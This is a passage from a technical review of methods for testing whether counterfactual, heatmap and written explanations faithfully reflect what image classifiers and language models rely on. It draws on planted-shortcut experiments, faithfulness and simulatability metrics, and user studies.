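The second step is to divide the test pictures into four groups, such as smiling and unsmiling faces with and without a tag, and average the accuracy over the groups. A classifier that uses only the tag gets every picture right in two groups and wrong in the other two, so it scores 50%. The smile classifier in the October 2025 paper scored 51.3%, so it relied almost entirely on the tag. The blond-hair classifier scored 72.7%, which suggests that it used both hair colour and sex. A counterfactual that changes only the shortcut would almost completely explain the smile classifier, but not the blond-hair classifier.

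The type of shortcut also affects which methods do well. Methods that make small edits have an advantage when the shortcut is a copyright tag. Bender and colleagues wanted to detect a bias towards small edits, so the shortcut in Square fills the background. They also used microscope images of tissue in which cancerous and non-cancerous samples tended to come from different hospitals. The hospitals stain and scan their samples differently, so this shortcut affects the colours of the whole image. A method should pass at least one test with a small shortcut and one with a shortcut that covers much of the image.

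Several papers have planted shortcuts of different strengths. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) added various artificial features to the training photographs of a blond-hair classifier at several rates. The October 2025 paper varied the strength from no correlation to perfect correlation. Both experiments mainly measured how well the classifier performed after repair. This is a less direct test than counting what the counterfactuals changed, because a repair can succeed for other reasons.

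The DiDAE paper planted a more natural shortcut. A classifier trained to tell fireboats from lifeboats was almost perfect, so Bender and colleagues kept only the fireboats with a visible jet of water and the lifeboats without one, and trained a new classifier on these. DiDAE then searched 6,144 possible editing directions for the shortcut. It ranked them by how many decisions they actually flipped, and the water jet came first with 92. A direction labelled "hertfordshire" had ranked second when DiDAE estimated the effects without generating images, but only 4 of its 309 estimated flips occurred in the generated images.

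This is good evidence that generating and testing the pictures adds something to the estimate. However, the test was easier than finding an unknown shortcut. Bender and colleagues had used the same water-jet direction to select the training photographs, so the right answer was certain to be among the options. Tests with any planted mark that the generator has learned to draw are easier for the same reason. A method that passes such a test can find this kind of shortcut, but if it fails, there is strong reason not to trust it with others.

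### Swapping the classifier

Another test is to replace the classifier while keeping the photographs, generator, settings and random noise the same. If the edits hardly change, they come from the generator. This extends the parameter-randomisation test for saliency maps, but the replacement classifier doesn't have to be a random network.

Väth and colleagues included a network with random weights among their seven classifiers. They expected DVCE to make no meaningful changes for it, since its gradients carry no information about the classes. DVCE never changed this network's decision, but other classifiers assigned 14% to 23% of the resulting pictures to the target class. The pictures also changed nearly as much as those made for ConvNeXt (0.26 against 0.29 on a scale of visible difference).

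The cause was the second, robust classifier that helps to guide DVCE. When Väth and colleagues removed it, the share of convincing pictures for the random network fell to between 0% and 4%. This confirms that a helper classifier can add features it has learned for the target class to an explanation of another classifier. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every picture that does not flip the classifier under study. This would have removed all the pictures for the random network, but it cannot solve the problem for a trained one, because a faint adversarial change may flip the decision while the visible leopard spots come from the helper.

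*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a similar test of a method that edits a photograph to make part of a network respond more strongly. With the trained network, the edits made a photograph of a junco, a small bird, look more like the chosen bird species. As the researchers randomised more layers, the edits first drifted towards seemingly random targets and then almost stopped, because the penalty for changing the photograph outweighed the remaining signal. This is how a method should behave, but the test covered only one photograph.

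Replacing the classifier with a random network is a crude test that few methods will fail. A more informative test compares two working classifiers with a known difference, such as one trained on faces with the tag and one trained on the same faces without it. The counterfactual for the first should change the tag and leave the mouth alone, and the counterfactual for the second should do the opposite. If both counterfactuals change the mouth, the method has failed to show that the first classifier uses the tag.

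In the October 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues made this kind of comparison by generating counterfactuals with SCE before and after repairing classifiers. In the few examples they show, the edits to faces moved from the tag to the expression, and those in Square moved from the background to the small square. The repaired classifiers were also more accurate on balanced groups, which independently confirms that they had changed. A count over the whole test set would be stronger evidence than these examples.

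### Editing random regions

A further control for methods that edit only a chosen region is to edit random regions of the same size. Sobieski and colleagues did this with RCSB and found that random masks worked as well as regions from Grad-CAM. Ross and colleagues ran the same control with words. Guo and colleagues compared their adaptive mask with a fixed mask and one based on pixel differences. Their comparison shows which design works better, but a random mask would also show how much the location of the edit matters.

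For a fair comparison, the random regions should match the marked region in both size and how scattered they are. The simplest ways to get them are to move or rotate the marked region, which preserves its shape, or to use the region marked in another photograph. Using another photograph's region works particularly well for aligned face photographs. If a region from someone else's photograph does just as well, the map shows only where a feature such as the mouth usually is, not what mattered in this picture.

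The generator settings and the number of attempts should be the same for both kinds of region. A flip should count only if it also changes the decision of a model that imitates the classifier. A generator confined to an irrelevant patch of wall may still flip the classifier's decision with an adversarial pattern, and without this rule that flip would count as a success for the random region.

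## Testing whether a written explanation matches the classifier

An image classifier can't take a sentence as input, so researchers have often compared generated explanations with reasons that people wrote for the same examples, usually using BLEU, which scores shared wording. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple case in which this fails. If the correct answer is A and the model answers B, an explanation supporting A will score higher than one supporting B, because it is closer to the human explanation. The same problem arises when the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. People explain that a face is smiling by describing the mouth, so "because of the tag in the corner" would score close to zero even if the classifier used only the tag.

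An explanation's overlap with human reasons measures only its plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires running the classifier on new inputs and comparing its predictions with those the explanation implies. The tests for CAuSE and TEXTER did not check the stated reason in this way.

### Changing the evidence that the text names

The most direct test edits the photograph:

1. Pick out the evidence in the explanation, such as "raised corners of the mouth".
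2. Have an image editor change that evidence and nothing else. Call the result $x_E$.
3. Make a control edit of similar size to something the explanation does not mention. Call the result $x_C$.
4. Run the classifier on both pictures and average the difference over many photographs:

$$\text{Effect}=P_c(x_C)-P_c(x_E)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smile classifier gives the unsmiling woman with the tag a probability of 0.90 for "smiling". Removing the tag lowers this to 0.25, and removing a light switch from the wall lowers it to 0.88. Measured against the light-switch edit, the effect of the tag is 0.63. If lowering the corners of the mouth gives 0.87, the effect of the mouth is only 0.01, and an explanation based on the mouth fails.

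A control edit elsewhere in the picture tests whether the explanation names the right place. Testing whether it names the right property requires a control that changes something else in the same place, such as the colour of the lips. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a tool that could make both kinds of edit. The tool changes one aspect of an image according to a written instruction and records how a classifier's confidence changes.

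Researchers have developed this idea furthest for vision-language models that explain their own answers. The first version of Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT) required that changing a concept cited as decisive change the output in a predictable way (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025, *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*). This rule is too strict when the image contains more evidence than the model needs. A model may recognise a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and still rightly answer "car" when the headlights are removed.

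The newer version, in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026), therefore accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer cites the headlights as evidence. A language model gives each edit two marks of 0 or 1, one for whether the answer fits the edited picture and one for whether the explanation does. The score is the product of the two marks, averaged over all edits. In one example, a model cited the strings of a racket as evidence for its answer. When an editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model failed because it gave the same answer and still referred to strings.

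On 300 image-question pairs, the best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.60, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. All six are well behind today's leading models. Gemini's score fell from about 0.60 to about 0.54 when Ding and colleagues replaced the judge, the language model that extracts the concepts and marks the answers. Changing the image editor made a difference of only about 0.01. Still, the judge seems roughly as reliable as a person. Two annotators agreed on 88 of 100 edits, and the judge's marks matched theirs on 83 of those 88.

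EDCT has a more serious weakness for anyone looking for shortcuts, because the judge checks whether an answer fits the picture rather than whether it reflects what the model uses. Suppose an explanation correctly names the copyright tag, and removing the tag changes the answer from "smiling" to "not smiling". The judge could reasonably call this change unwarranted, since a tag has nothing to do with smiling, and mark down a faithful explanation. The EDCT score also includes no control edit. When the classifier's probabilities are available, comparing them directly avoids both problems.

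### Predicting the classifier's answers

An explanation should also help someone predict how the classifier will behave, which is called simulatability. To measure it, a person or a language model reads the explanation and predicts the classifier's answers on altered inputs. The test then compares these predictions with the classifier's actual answers.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find. On tasks with two possible answers, readers predicted the model's answer correctly about 80% of the time. Explanations that people found more factually correct and coherent did not predict the model's answers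 any better, which is further evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are separate.

An accuracy of 80% does not show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader can often guess the answer from the input alone. Hase and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy that the predictor reaches without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide by the largest improvement that was possible:

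$$\text{Normalised gain}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

A constructed example uses 20 altered face photographs, five for each combination of smiling or unsmiling and tag or no tag. The classifier answers "smiling" when there is a tag and "unsmiling" when there isn't, except that it correctly classifies one smiling face without a tag and one unsmiling face with a tag. A person predicting the classifier's answers without an explanation bases their predictions on the mouth.

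| Explanation the predictor reads | Correct predictions | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 20 (60%) | – | – |
| "Because the corners of the mouth are raised" | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 points | 0% |
| "Because of the copyright tag" | 18 of 20 (90%) | 30 points | 75% |

The explanation about the mouth predicts 60% of the answers correctly, which is no better than the predictor would have guessed without it. The result also depends on which photographs are used. With only the ten in which smile and tag go together, both explanations would predict every answer, and the test could not distinguish between them.

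An explanation can help the predictor simply by giving away the answer if the predictor is tested on the original input. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations give away the answer about 85% of the time for one set of commonsense questions. They correct for this by computing the gain separately for explanations that give the answer away and those that don't, then averaging the two. Mayne and colleagues avoid most of the problem by testing on altered inputs and showing the predictor the original answer in both conditions.

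They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as descriptions of two patients who differ in at most two features. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, predicted their answers. Every tested model's explanations improved the predictions, with an average normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. However, for the ten models they report in detail, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

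As a further control on these gains, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, the models' own explanations had a normalised gain of 30.2% to 35.9%, and the replacements 28.0% to 33.2%. The researchers take the difference, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But explanations from outside models, which knew only the case and the answer, still produced about nine tenths of the gain. For an image classifier, the equivalent control is an explanation from a vision-language model that has seen only the photograph and the label, and a method meant to reveal the classifier's reasons should outperform it.

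An unreliable predictor can also undermine the test. Chen and colleagues found that on factual questions, GPT-4 agreed with human predictors almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On a second task, which asked for the better of two replies, human predictors agreed with each other at only 0.27. An automatic predictor can therefore reasonably replace a person only where people agree on what the explanation implies.

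### Testing the heatmap beside the text

Many systems show a heatmap next to the text as proof that the answer comes from the picture. The deletion and insertion scores test whether the classifier depends on the places the map ranks highest. Let $x_{-q}$ be the photograph after a program has blanked out the highest-ranked fraction $q$ of its pixels, and $x_{+q}$ a blank image to which the program has restored only those pixels. Then

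$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1 P_c(x_{-q})\,dq,\qquad \text{Insertion}=\int_0^1 P_c(x_{+q})\,dq$$

A good map has a low deletion score, because the probability falls early, and a high insertion score, because it rises early. Suppose one map ranks the tag first, and blanking out the picture in four equal steps takes the probability of "smiling" from 0.90 to 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. Its deletion score is about 0.24. If another map ranks the face first and the probability goes from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10, its deletion score is about 0.61.

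Neither score means much without a control, because any classifier eventually fails on blanked-out pictures, and neither tests the property that the text names.

In July 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, published an audit of the heatmaps that medical vision-language models provide with their answers about chest X-rays. Most of these maps show the model's attention weights. The audit had three parts:

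- Overlap with controls. On 637 X-rays, they compared the attention inside a box that radiologists had drawn around the finding with the attention inside boxes that they had moved elsewhere or resized. For the base version of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the correct box had the lowest share, 3.7%, compared with 4.2% to 5.2% for the controls.
- Radiologists' outlines. On 643 X-rays, no method of making a map for a vision-language model put more than 22% of the saliency inside the outline of the finding.
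- Patch occlusion. They greyed out each of 256 patches in turn, recorded how much this weakened the model's answer, and correlated the results with the attention map. For three versions of MedGemma, the correlation was between −0.17 and −0.05. The patches with the most attention therefore tended to matter slightly less than the others.

One model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14 between its map and the X-ray's influence on its answer. But the X-ray had almost no influence, since the model gave the same answer without it 99.1% of the time. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that every vision-language model failed at least one test, whereas two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, explained with Grad-CAM, passed all three.

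The negative result for attention maps is convincing, but the contrast with the classifiers is less clear. One of the classifiers put only 20.9% of its saliency inside the outlines, so a figure below 22% does not by itself show failure. The paper gives no occlusion correlation for the classifiers and an insertion score for only one of them. That score beat a random ranking by 0.024, but the differences for the vision-language models were as large as that in some cases. The result also varied between datasets, with slightly positive correlations of 0.05 to 0.06 for MedGemma on a second set of X-rays.

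Another model, CheXagent, provides no attention map, so it was tested by covering the region radiologists had boxed and comparing the effect with that of covering a random region of the same size. Covering the boxed region had a clearly larger effect on one dataset but not on the other. A model can therefore use the right region on some data even if no heatmap shows it.

*AnswerMap* (September 2026) cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips and shows the model each strip on its own, with a question such as "is the truck in this band?" The cell where row $i$ and column $j$ cross gets the value $M_{ij}=p_i\,p_j$, where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the model's probabilities of "yes" for that row and column. This takes 16 queries, compared with 65 for covering each cell in turn, and needs no access to the model's internals. If the image has two trucks in different rows and columns,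 the map also highlights the two empty cells where one truck's row crosses the other's column.

The paper tests the map in two ways. For agreement, the model points at the object it was asked about, and the score is the probability that the map ranks this point above a random cell. For deletion, a program greys out the eight highest-ranked of the 64 cells and asks the question again. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model:

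| Map | Agreement (chance is 0.5) | Correct answers that change after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53.4% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 0.65 | 48.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% |

The agreement score was exactly 0.5 with a blank image and 0.48 with another photograph, and these two controls confirm that the map depends on the picture. On the deletion test, though, AnswerMap is hardly better than covering cells. On three other models it was ahead by less than one percentage point, so its main advantage there is needing only a quarter of the queries.

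The agreement test can also pass without showing why the model gave its answer, because the map and the pointing both come from asking the same model where something is. If the smile classifier were a vision-language model and we asked it which strips contain a smile, it would probably mark the mouth even if its classification depended on the tag, and only the deletion test would reveal that dependence.

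### When a language model explains its own answer

If the classifier is a language model, a user can ask it to write a counterfactual for its own answer. The user can easily test this explanation by having the same model classify the altered input in a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gave seven language models simple decisions, such as whether a house costs more than $1.5 million given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. There were so few possible houses (1,600) that they could run each model on all of them and find the smallest change that would flip its answer. They then measured how far a model's own counterfactual $z'$ overshot this nearest one, $z_M$, starting from the original $z$:

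$$\text{Excess distance}=d(z,z')-d(z,z_M)$$

When simply asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 always gave one that flipped its own answer, but the average excess distance was 0.16 to 0.50 on three tasks, on a scale where 1 spans the whole dataset. To raise a house above the price limit, it chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases. Such an answer is correct but reveals almost nothing about where the model's decision changes. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little to flip their answers. On the income prediction task, the average flip rate fell from 97% to 36%.

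A likely cause of these failures is that the models did not try to predict their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt to do so in 30 samples of written reasoning from one DeepSeek model, although instructing the model to try raised its flip rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Inconsistent answers do not explain the failures, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic does not explain them either, since the reasoning models among the seven could compare distances almost perfectly.

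Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that success depends strongly on model size. They asked ten open models to make minimal edits to film reviews and to pairs of sentences. On the reviews, the average flip rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. The higher rate looks more encouraging than the 2025 result, but the tasks differ. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" will change the label that almost any competent model gives a film review, so the edit need not reveal anything particular to the model that wrote it. Running the edited reviews through other models would help check for this. If their labels flip just as often, the explanation describes how reviews work in general. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the text stayed the same, but this does not show how much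 an edit exceeded the smallest change that would flip the label.

Their experiment also shows that an explanation can become more plausible without becoming more faithful. In one condition, the model first listed the words that had caused its answer and then changed only those. In 18 of 20 settings, a larger share of the edits fell on evidence people had marked than when the model was asked directly. The flip rate rose in only 11 settings and fell in the other nine.

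### Finding the cause of a failed test

When an edit does not change the decision as the explanation implies, the explanation may be wrong, or the tool may have made the edit badly, so it makes sense to check the edit first. Ding and colleagues automate this check by outlining the target object and counting the changed pixels. They accept an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and less than 30% of those outside did. Two people also judged 128 edits, and the check agreed with one of them in 90% of cases and with the other in 95%. But it allows changes to almost a third of the background, which is too much when the suspected cause is a small tag in the corner. A stricter limit, or pasting back the original pixels outside the outline, would be safer.

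The control edits can expose another fault in the editor. If they move the classifier's score as much as the real edits do, the classifier is probably reacting to traces the editor leaves. A classifier with a planted shortcut can show whether the editor removes what it is supposed to. If the score does not fall after the editor tries to remove the tag, the editor has not really removed it. Repeating the test with a second editor is also useful.

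Once the edits are sound, testing the text and the heatmap separately narrows down the cause. "Yes" means the score falls clearly more than it does after the control edit.

| Score falls after changing what the text names | Score falls after removing what the map marks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The text is wrong, or names the wrong property of the right place |
| Yes | No | The map is wrong |
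| No | No | Both are wrong, or the remaining evidence is enough for the decision |
| Yes | Yes | Neither test has found a fault |

The first row has two possible causes, and a control edit in the same place can tell them apart. If the text names the corners of the mouth and changing the lip colour lowers the score, the text identifies the right place but the wrong property. For the third row, the next step is to change all the named evidence at once. If the classifier recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing any one of them may not lower the score, but removing all three should. If the score still does not fall, the classifier must be using something that neither the text nor the map identifies.

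A simulatability test can also fail because of the predictor. Researchers can check for this by giving the predictor one explanation known to be right and one known to be wrong, which are easy to produce with a planted shortcut. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check by making a model argue for the answer it had not chosen. Predictions based on its explanations fell from 83.4% to 38.2% accuracy, so the test could at least distinguish genuine explanations from forced ones.

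## Testing whether people understand the classifier better

Language models made many of the predictions in the simulatability tests, but explanations are meant for people, who can study a faithful explanation without learning anything from it. Researchers seldom check whether this happens. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations reported any user test, and only 7% compared one method with another.

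The existing experiments set people very different tasks, and a good result means something different in each.

| Task | What participants do | What success shows | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Say what the classifier will answer for a new picture | They can anticipate the classifier | The picture alone, or the explanation, gives the answer away |
| Spotting a shortcut | Say which features the classifier uses | They know what its decisions depend on | Some shortcuts are easy to see without help |
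| Choosing the better model | Say which of two classifiers to trust | They can compare classifiers | A list of past answers may be enough |
| Learning a category | Classify new pictures themselves | The explanation points to useful features | Success says little about the classifier |
| Rating | Score their satisfaction, trust or confidence | They like the explanation | A wrong explanation can be just as likeable |

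In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) considered asking people whether a classifier was fit for use, but dropped the idea after participants in pilot studies approved a classifier they knew was biased.

Some studies only test whether people can interpret the explanation. *Explaining in Style* (2021) reports a user study of StylEx, the GAN method that changes one visible property at a time. In one part, participants could match animations of the same property. In a second part, other participants described each change in one to four words. They all used the word "glasses" for the property that had the most effect on the classifier of perceived age. For every StylEx property except one, all the descriptions had a word in common, while an older method achieved this for fewer than half of its properties. This check is useful because people can't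 learn from an animation they can't interpret. But the participants never had to say anything about the classifier, so the study does not show that they understood it.

### Heatmaps and the classifier's next answer

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a classifier would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones with the classifier's results. The classifier had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and reported an animal that was not there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, but never for the photograph they were asked about. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score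 back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Some participants in each half also saw the classifier's numerical scores.

Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the heatmaps had no effect, was 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The numerical scores made no significant difference.

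Even the better figure is poor, because the classifier reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs and someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants tended to assume that the classifier would be right, expecting a correct answer in 67.3% of cases when it was correct in only 42.9%. They predicted 79.4% of its correct detections but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. A heatmap is particularly unhelpful for a miss because, as Alqaraawi and colleagues point out, it highlights very little and cannot show what the classifier failed to find.

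The heatmaps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the classifier used. In the groups that saw heatmaps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a heatmap can highlight, such as legs or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6% in the other groups. People who saw no heatmaps mentioned colour and background more often. If a classifier relied on the colour or brightness of the whole image, a heatmap might therefore draw attention away from the real reason, though the experiment did not test this.

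Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked whether the quality of the maps was the problem. Their 43 participants, who all had some experience with machine learning, did two tasks. In the first, they compared two classifiers meant to detect trains and buses, one trained on correctly labelled photographs and the other on mislabelled photographs of cars, vans and trucks. After seeing 32 examples, participants judged which classifier was more likely to be right about each of 12 new photographs and answered three questions about which to install at a station. In the second task, they predicted whether a single classifier's answer would change after a program blurred a large rectangle in the photograph.

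One group received no maps. The others received maps from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an idealised method that Im and colleagues had designed to reveal as much as possible. In the first task, the difference between the two classifiers' idealised maps always indicated the right answer. In the second, the idealised map highlighted a vehicle if one was present and the classifier had detected it, and showed random speckles if the classifier had detected none. Some groups saw maps only with the examples, and others also saw them with the test photographs.

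| Maps | Better model: examples only | Better model: test photographs too | Effect of blurring: examples only | Effect of blurring: test photographs too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% | 63.1% | 58.3% |
| Idealised | 72.2% | 75.6% | 54.2% | 68.1% |

Without maps, participants scored 67.8% on choosing the better model and 56.9% on the effect of blurring. None of the 12 differences from these scores was significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Each group had only about six people, and the margin of error was around ten percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Anyone who had worked out the idealised map's rule could have answered all 12 questions about individual photographs correctly and scored at least 80%. The group that saw this map with the test photographs averaged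 75.6%, so at least some of them did not work out the rule.

The results only partly support Im and colleagues' conclusion that the maps at least helped people describe the classifiers more accurately. The improvement appeared only with idealised maps, and only when people compared the two classifiers. In that task, 41.7% of people with idealised maps mentioned that one classifier mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In the blurring task, the maps seem to have hindered people. Of those without maps, 83.3% mentioned the simple pattern that blurring did not change the answer if the classifier had found no vehicle to begin with, but only 33.3% did with idealised maps and 12.5% with the other two. Some people with Grad-CAM maps proposed more elaborate theories, such as that the classifier "looks for streaks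 of similar colour that form a pattern". The groups were very small (16.7% is one person out of six), but the results show how a heatmap could distract someone from evidence already in the classifier's answers.

### Counterfactuals against heatmaps

A counterfactual should help most when the evidence for every class is in the same place. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) studies such a case, a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Pneumonia makes parts of the lungs look cloudy, so a heatmap may highlight the lungs whether the classifier's decision is "pneumonia" or "healthy". The method trains two GAN generators, one to turn "pneumonia" images into "healthy" ones and one to do the reverse, and includes the classifier's decision in the training. The resulting images flipped 94.7% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 37.8% for images from generators trained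 without the classifier.

The 118 participants, few of whom had any experience of health care, each saw one kind of explanation: counterfactuals, LIME or LRP. They had to predict the classifier's answer for 12 X-rays, half of which it had got wrong. They could use a slider to blend each X-ray into its counterfactual or, in the LIME and LRP groups, to add the heatmap. The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's answers far better. Its average score was higher by about one and a half times the typical spread of individual scores (1.47 compared with LRP and 1.55 compared with LIME).

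Much of this advantage may come from the test itself, because participants saw the explanation for the image they were judging. A counterfactual moves towards the class the classifier did not choose. If the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the classifier must have predicted "pneumonia", and a participant can work this out without knowing how it reached that prediction. The heatmaps did not reveal the prediction in this way. To test understanding, the experiment would have needed new X-rays without explanations, as in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues. It also had no group without explanations, so the result cannot show whether the heatmaps helped, did nothing or did harm.

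Participants also described what they thought the classifier relied on, which is better evidence. Mertes and colleagues gave points for mentioning cloudy or clear lungs, and the counterfactual group scored higher than both heatmap groups, by 0.85 and 0.66 times the typical spread. People in the heatmap groups more often named places, such as the abdomen or the area around the lungs. But the researchers assumed that the classifier relied on cloudiness, because cloudiness defines the "pneumonia" label in the dataset. If the classifier also used something near the abdomen, participants who correctly saw this in the heatmap would have received no points for it. Testing a classifier with a planted shortcut would have avoided this uncertainty.

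### Counterfactuals against plain examples

Sixt and colleagues planted shortcuts and compared explanations with a much simpler alternative, a page of pictures sorted by the classifier's output. They invented two animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Peeky's legs point inwards and Stretchy's point outwards. When the position of the legs was ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour could help the classifier tell them apart. The shape of the blocks also correlated with the class, but the background and the animal's posture did not.

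They then changed one feature at a time to check which ones the classifier used. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its decisions, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. The flip rates for shape and background were close, so they also examined whether each change moved the classifier's score in a consistent direction. A straight line explained 75% of the variation in the score for colour and 31% for shape, but less than 1% for the background.

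The counterfactuals came from an invertible network, which turns a picture into a feature vector without losing information and can therefore also run backwards. If $\varphi$ computes the features and $w$ contains the weights of the final linear classifier, the counterfactual is

$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size and direction of the change. This avoids a separate generator that might add its own habits to the picture. A third group saw automatically discovered concepts, which the program displayed by highlighting regions in example pictures. All groups saw the same number of images.

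Participants judged whether each of five features was relevant to the classifier. Sixt and colleagues excluded people who misunderstood the task, and the table shows the share of correct answers from the remaining 192. Guessing would give 50%.

| Feature | Relevant? | Sorted examples | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
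| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

On average, people did better with counterfactuals than with sorted examples, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.441). This average combines two opposite effects. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour shortcut, which was hard to notice in the sorted examples, but also made them more likely to wrongly suspect the background. The differences for legs, colour and background were all significant, although Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons.

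The wrong suspicions arose because the background changed slightly in the counterfactuals, by about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Twenty-one people wrote that they had noticed this, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. Such a small change would barely affect a score such as sparsity, but a person looking for a hidden reason may take it as a clue.

The concept group did worse than guessing. Several participants pointed out that the program had highlighted the whole animal, so they could not separate colour, shape and position. Heatmaps are known for this weakness, and Sixt and colleagues had designed the animals partly to expose it. The experiment leaves open whether highlighting helps when a shortcut occupies its own part of the image, as the copyright tag does.

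### Learning to tell birds apart

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether people learn from it. If a classifier distinguishes two similar birds better than most people can, its explanations might show learners where to look. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) makes counterfactuals for this purpose without a generative model. The program takes a photograph of each species and divides the classifier's internal features for both into a grid of cells. It then replaces cells from the first photograph with cells from the second, one at a time, choosing the replacement that most increases the second species' score. The explanation marks the swapped regions in both photographs, for example the two beaks.

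In the experiment, 26 graduate students practised on nine photographs of two species and then classified five more without help. When they made a mistake during practice, they saw either the counterfactual regions, a Grad-CAM map or just a message that the answer was wrong. They later classified 78.8% of the photographs correctly after seeing counterfactual regions, 74.3% after Grad-CAM and 71.1% after the plain message. The order is as hoped, but the differences are uncertain. The advantage of counterfactual regions over the plain message was significant only at the 87% confidence level, where 95% is usual, and their advantage over Grad-CAM only at 51%.

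Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, improved the method by making the program favour comparisons between matching body parts, such as two beaks rather than a beak and a wing. They tested it with 25 online workers on 155 pairs of species. During the lessons, everything outside the marked regions was blurred, so the workers could learn only from what the explanation showed. The workers classified 80.5% of the test images correctly with the new method, 76.7% with that of Goyal and colleagues and 77.4% with another earlier method. When Vandenhende and colleagues selected photographs on which their method was much better at matching parts, the scores were 82.1%, 64.3% and 62.8%, respectively. This selection deliberately exaggerates the benefit, but the result supports the idea that people learn more from comparing matching parts. No group studied whole photographs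 without explanations, so even 80.5% might be worse than people would achieve that way.

If an explanation helps people learn to identify birds, that isn't evidence that it is faithful to the classifier, because marking the beak helps a learner whether or not the classifier uses it. If a classifier recognised a seabird by the water behind it, a faithful explanation would highlight the water and teach people little about the bird.

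### The changes people would make themselves

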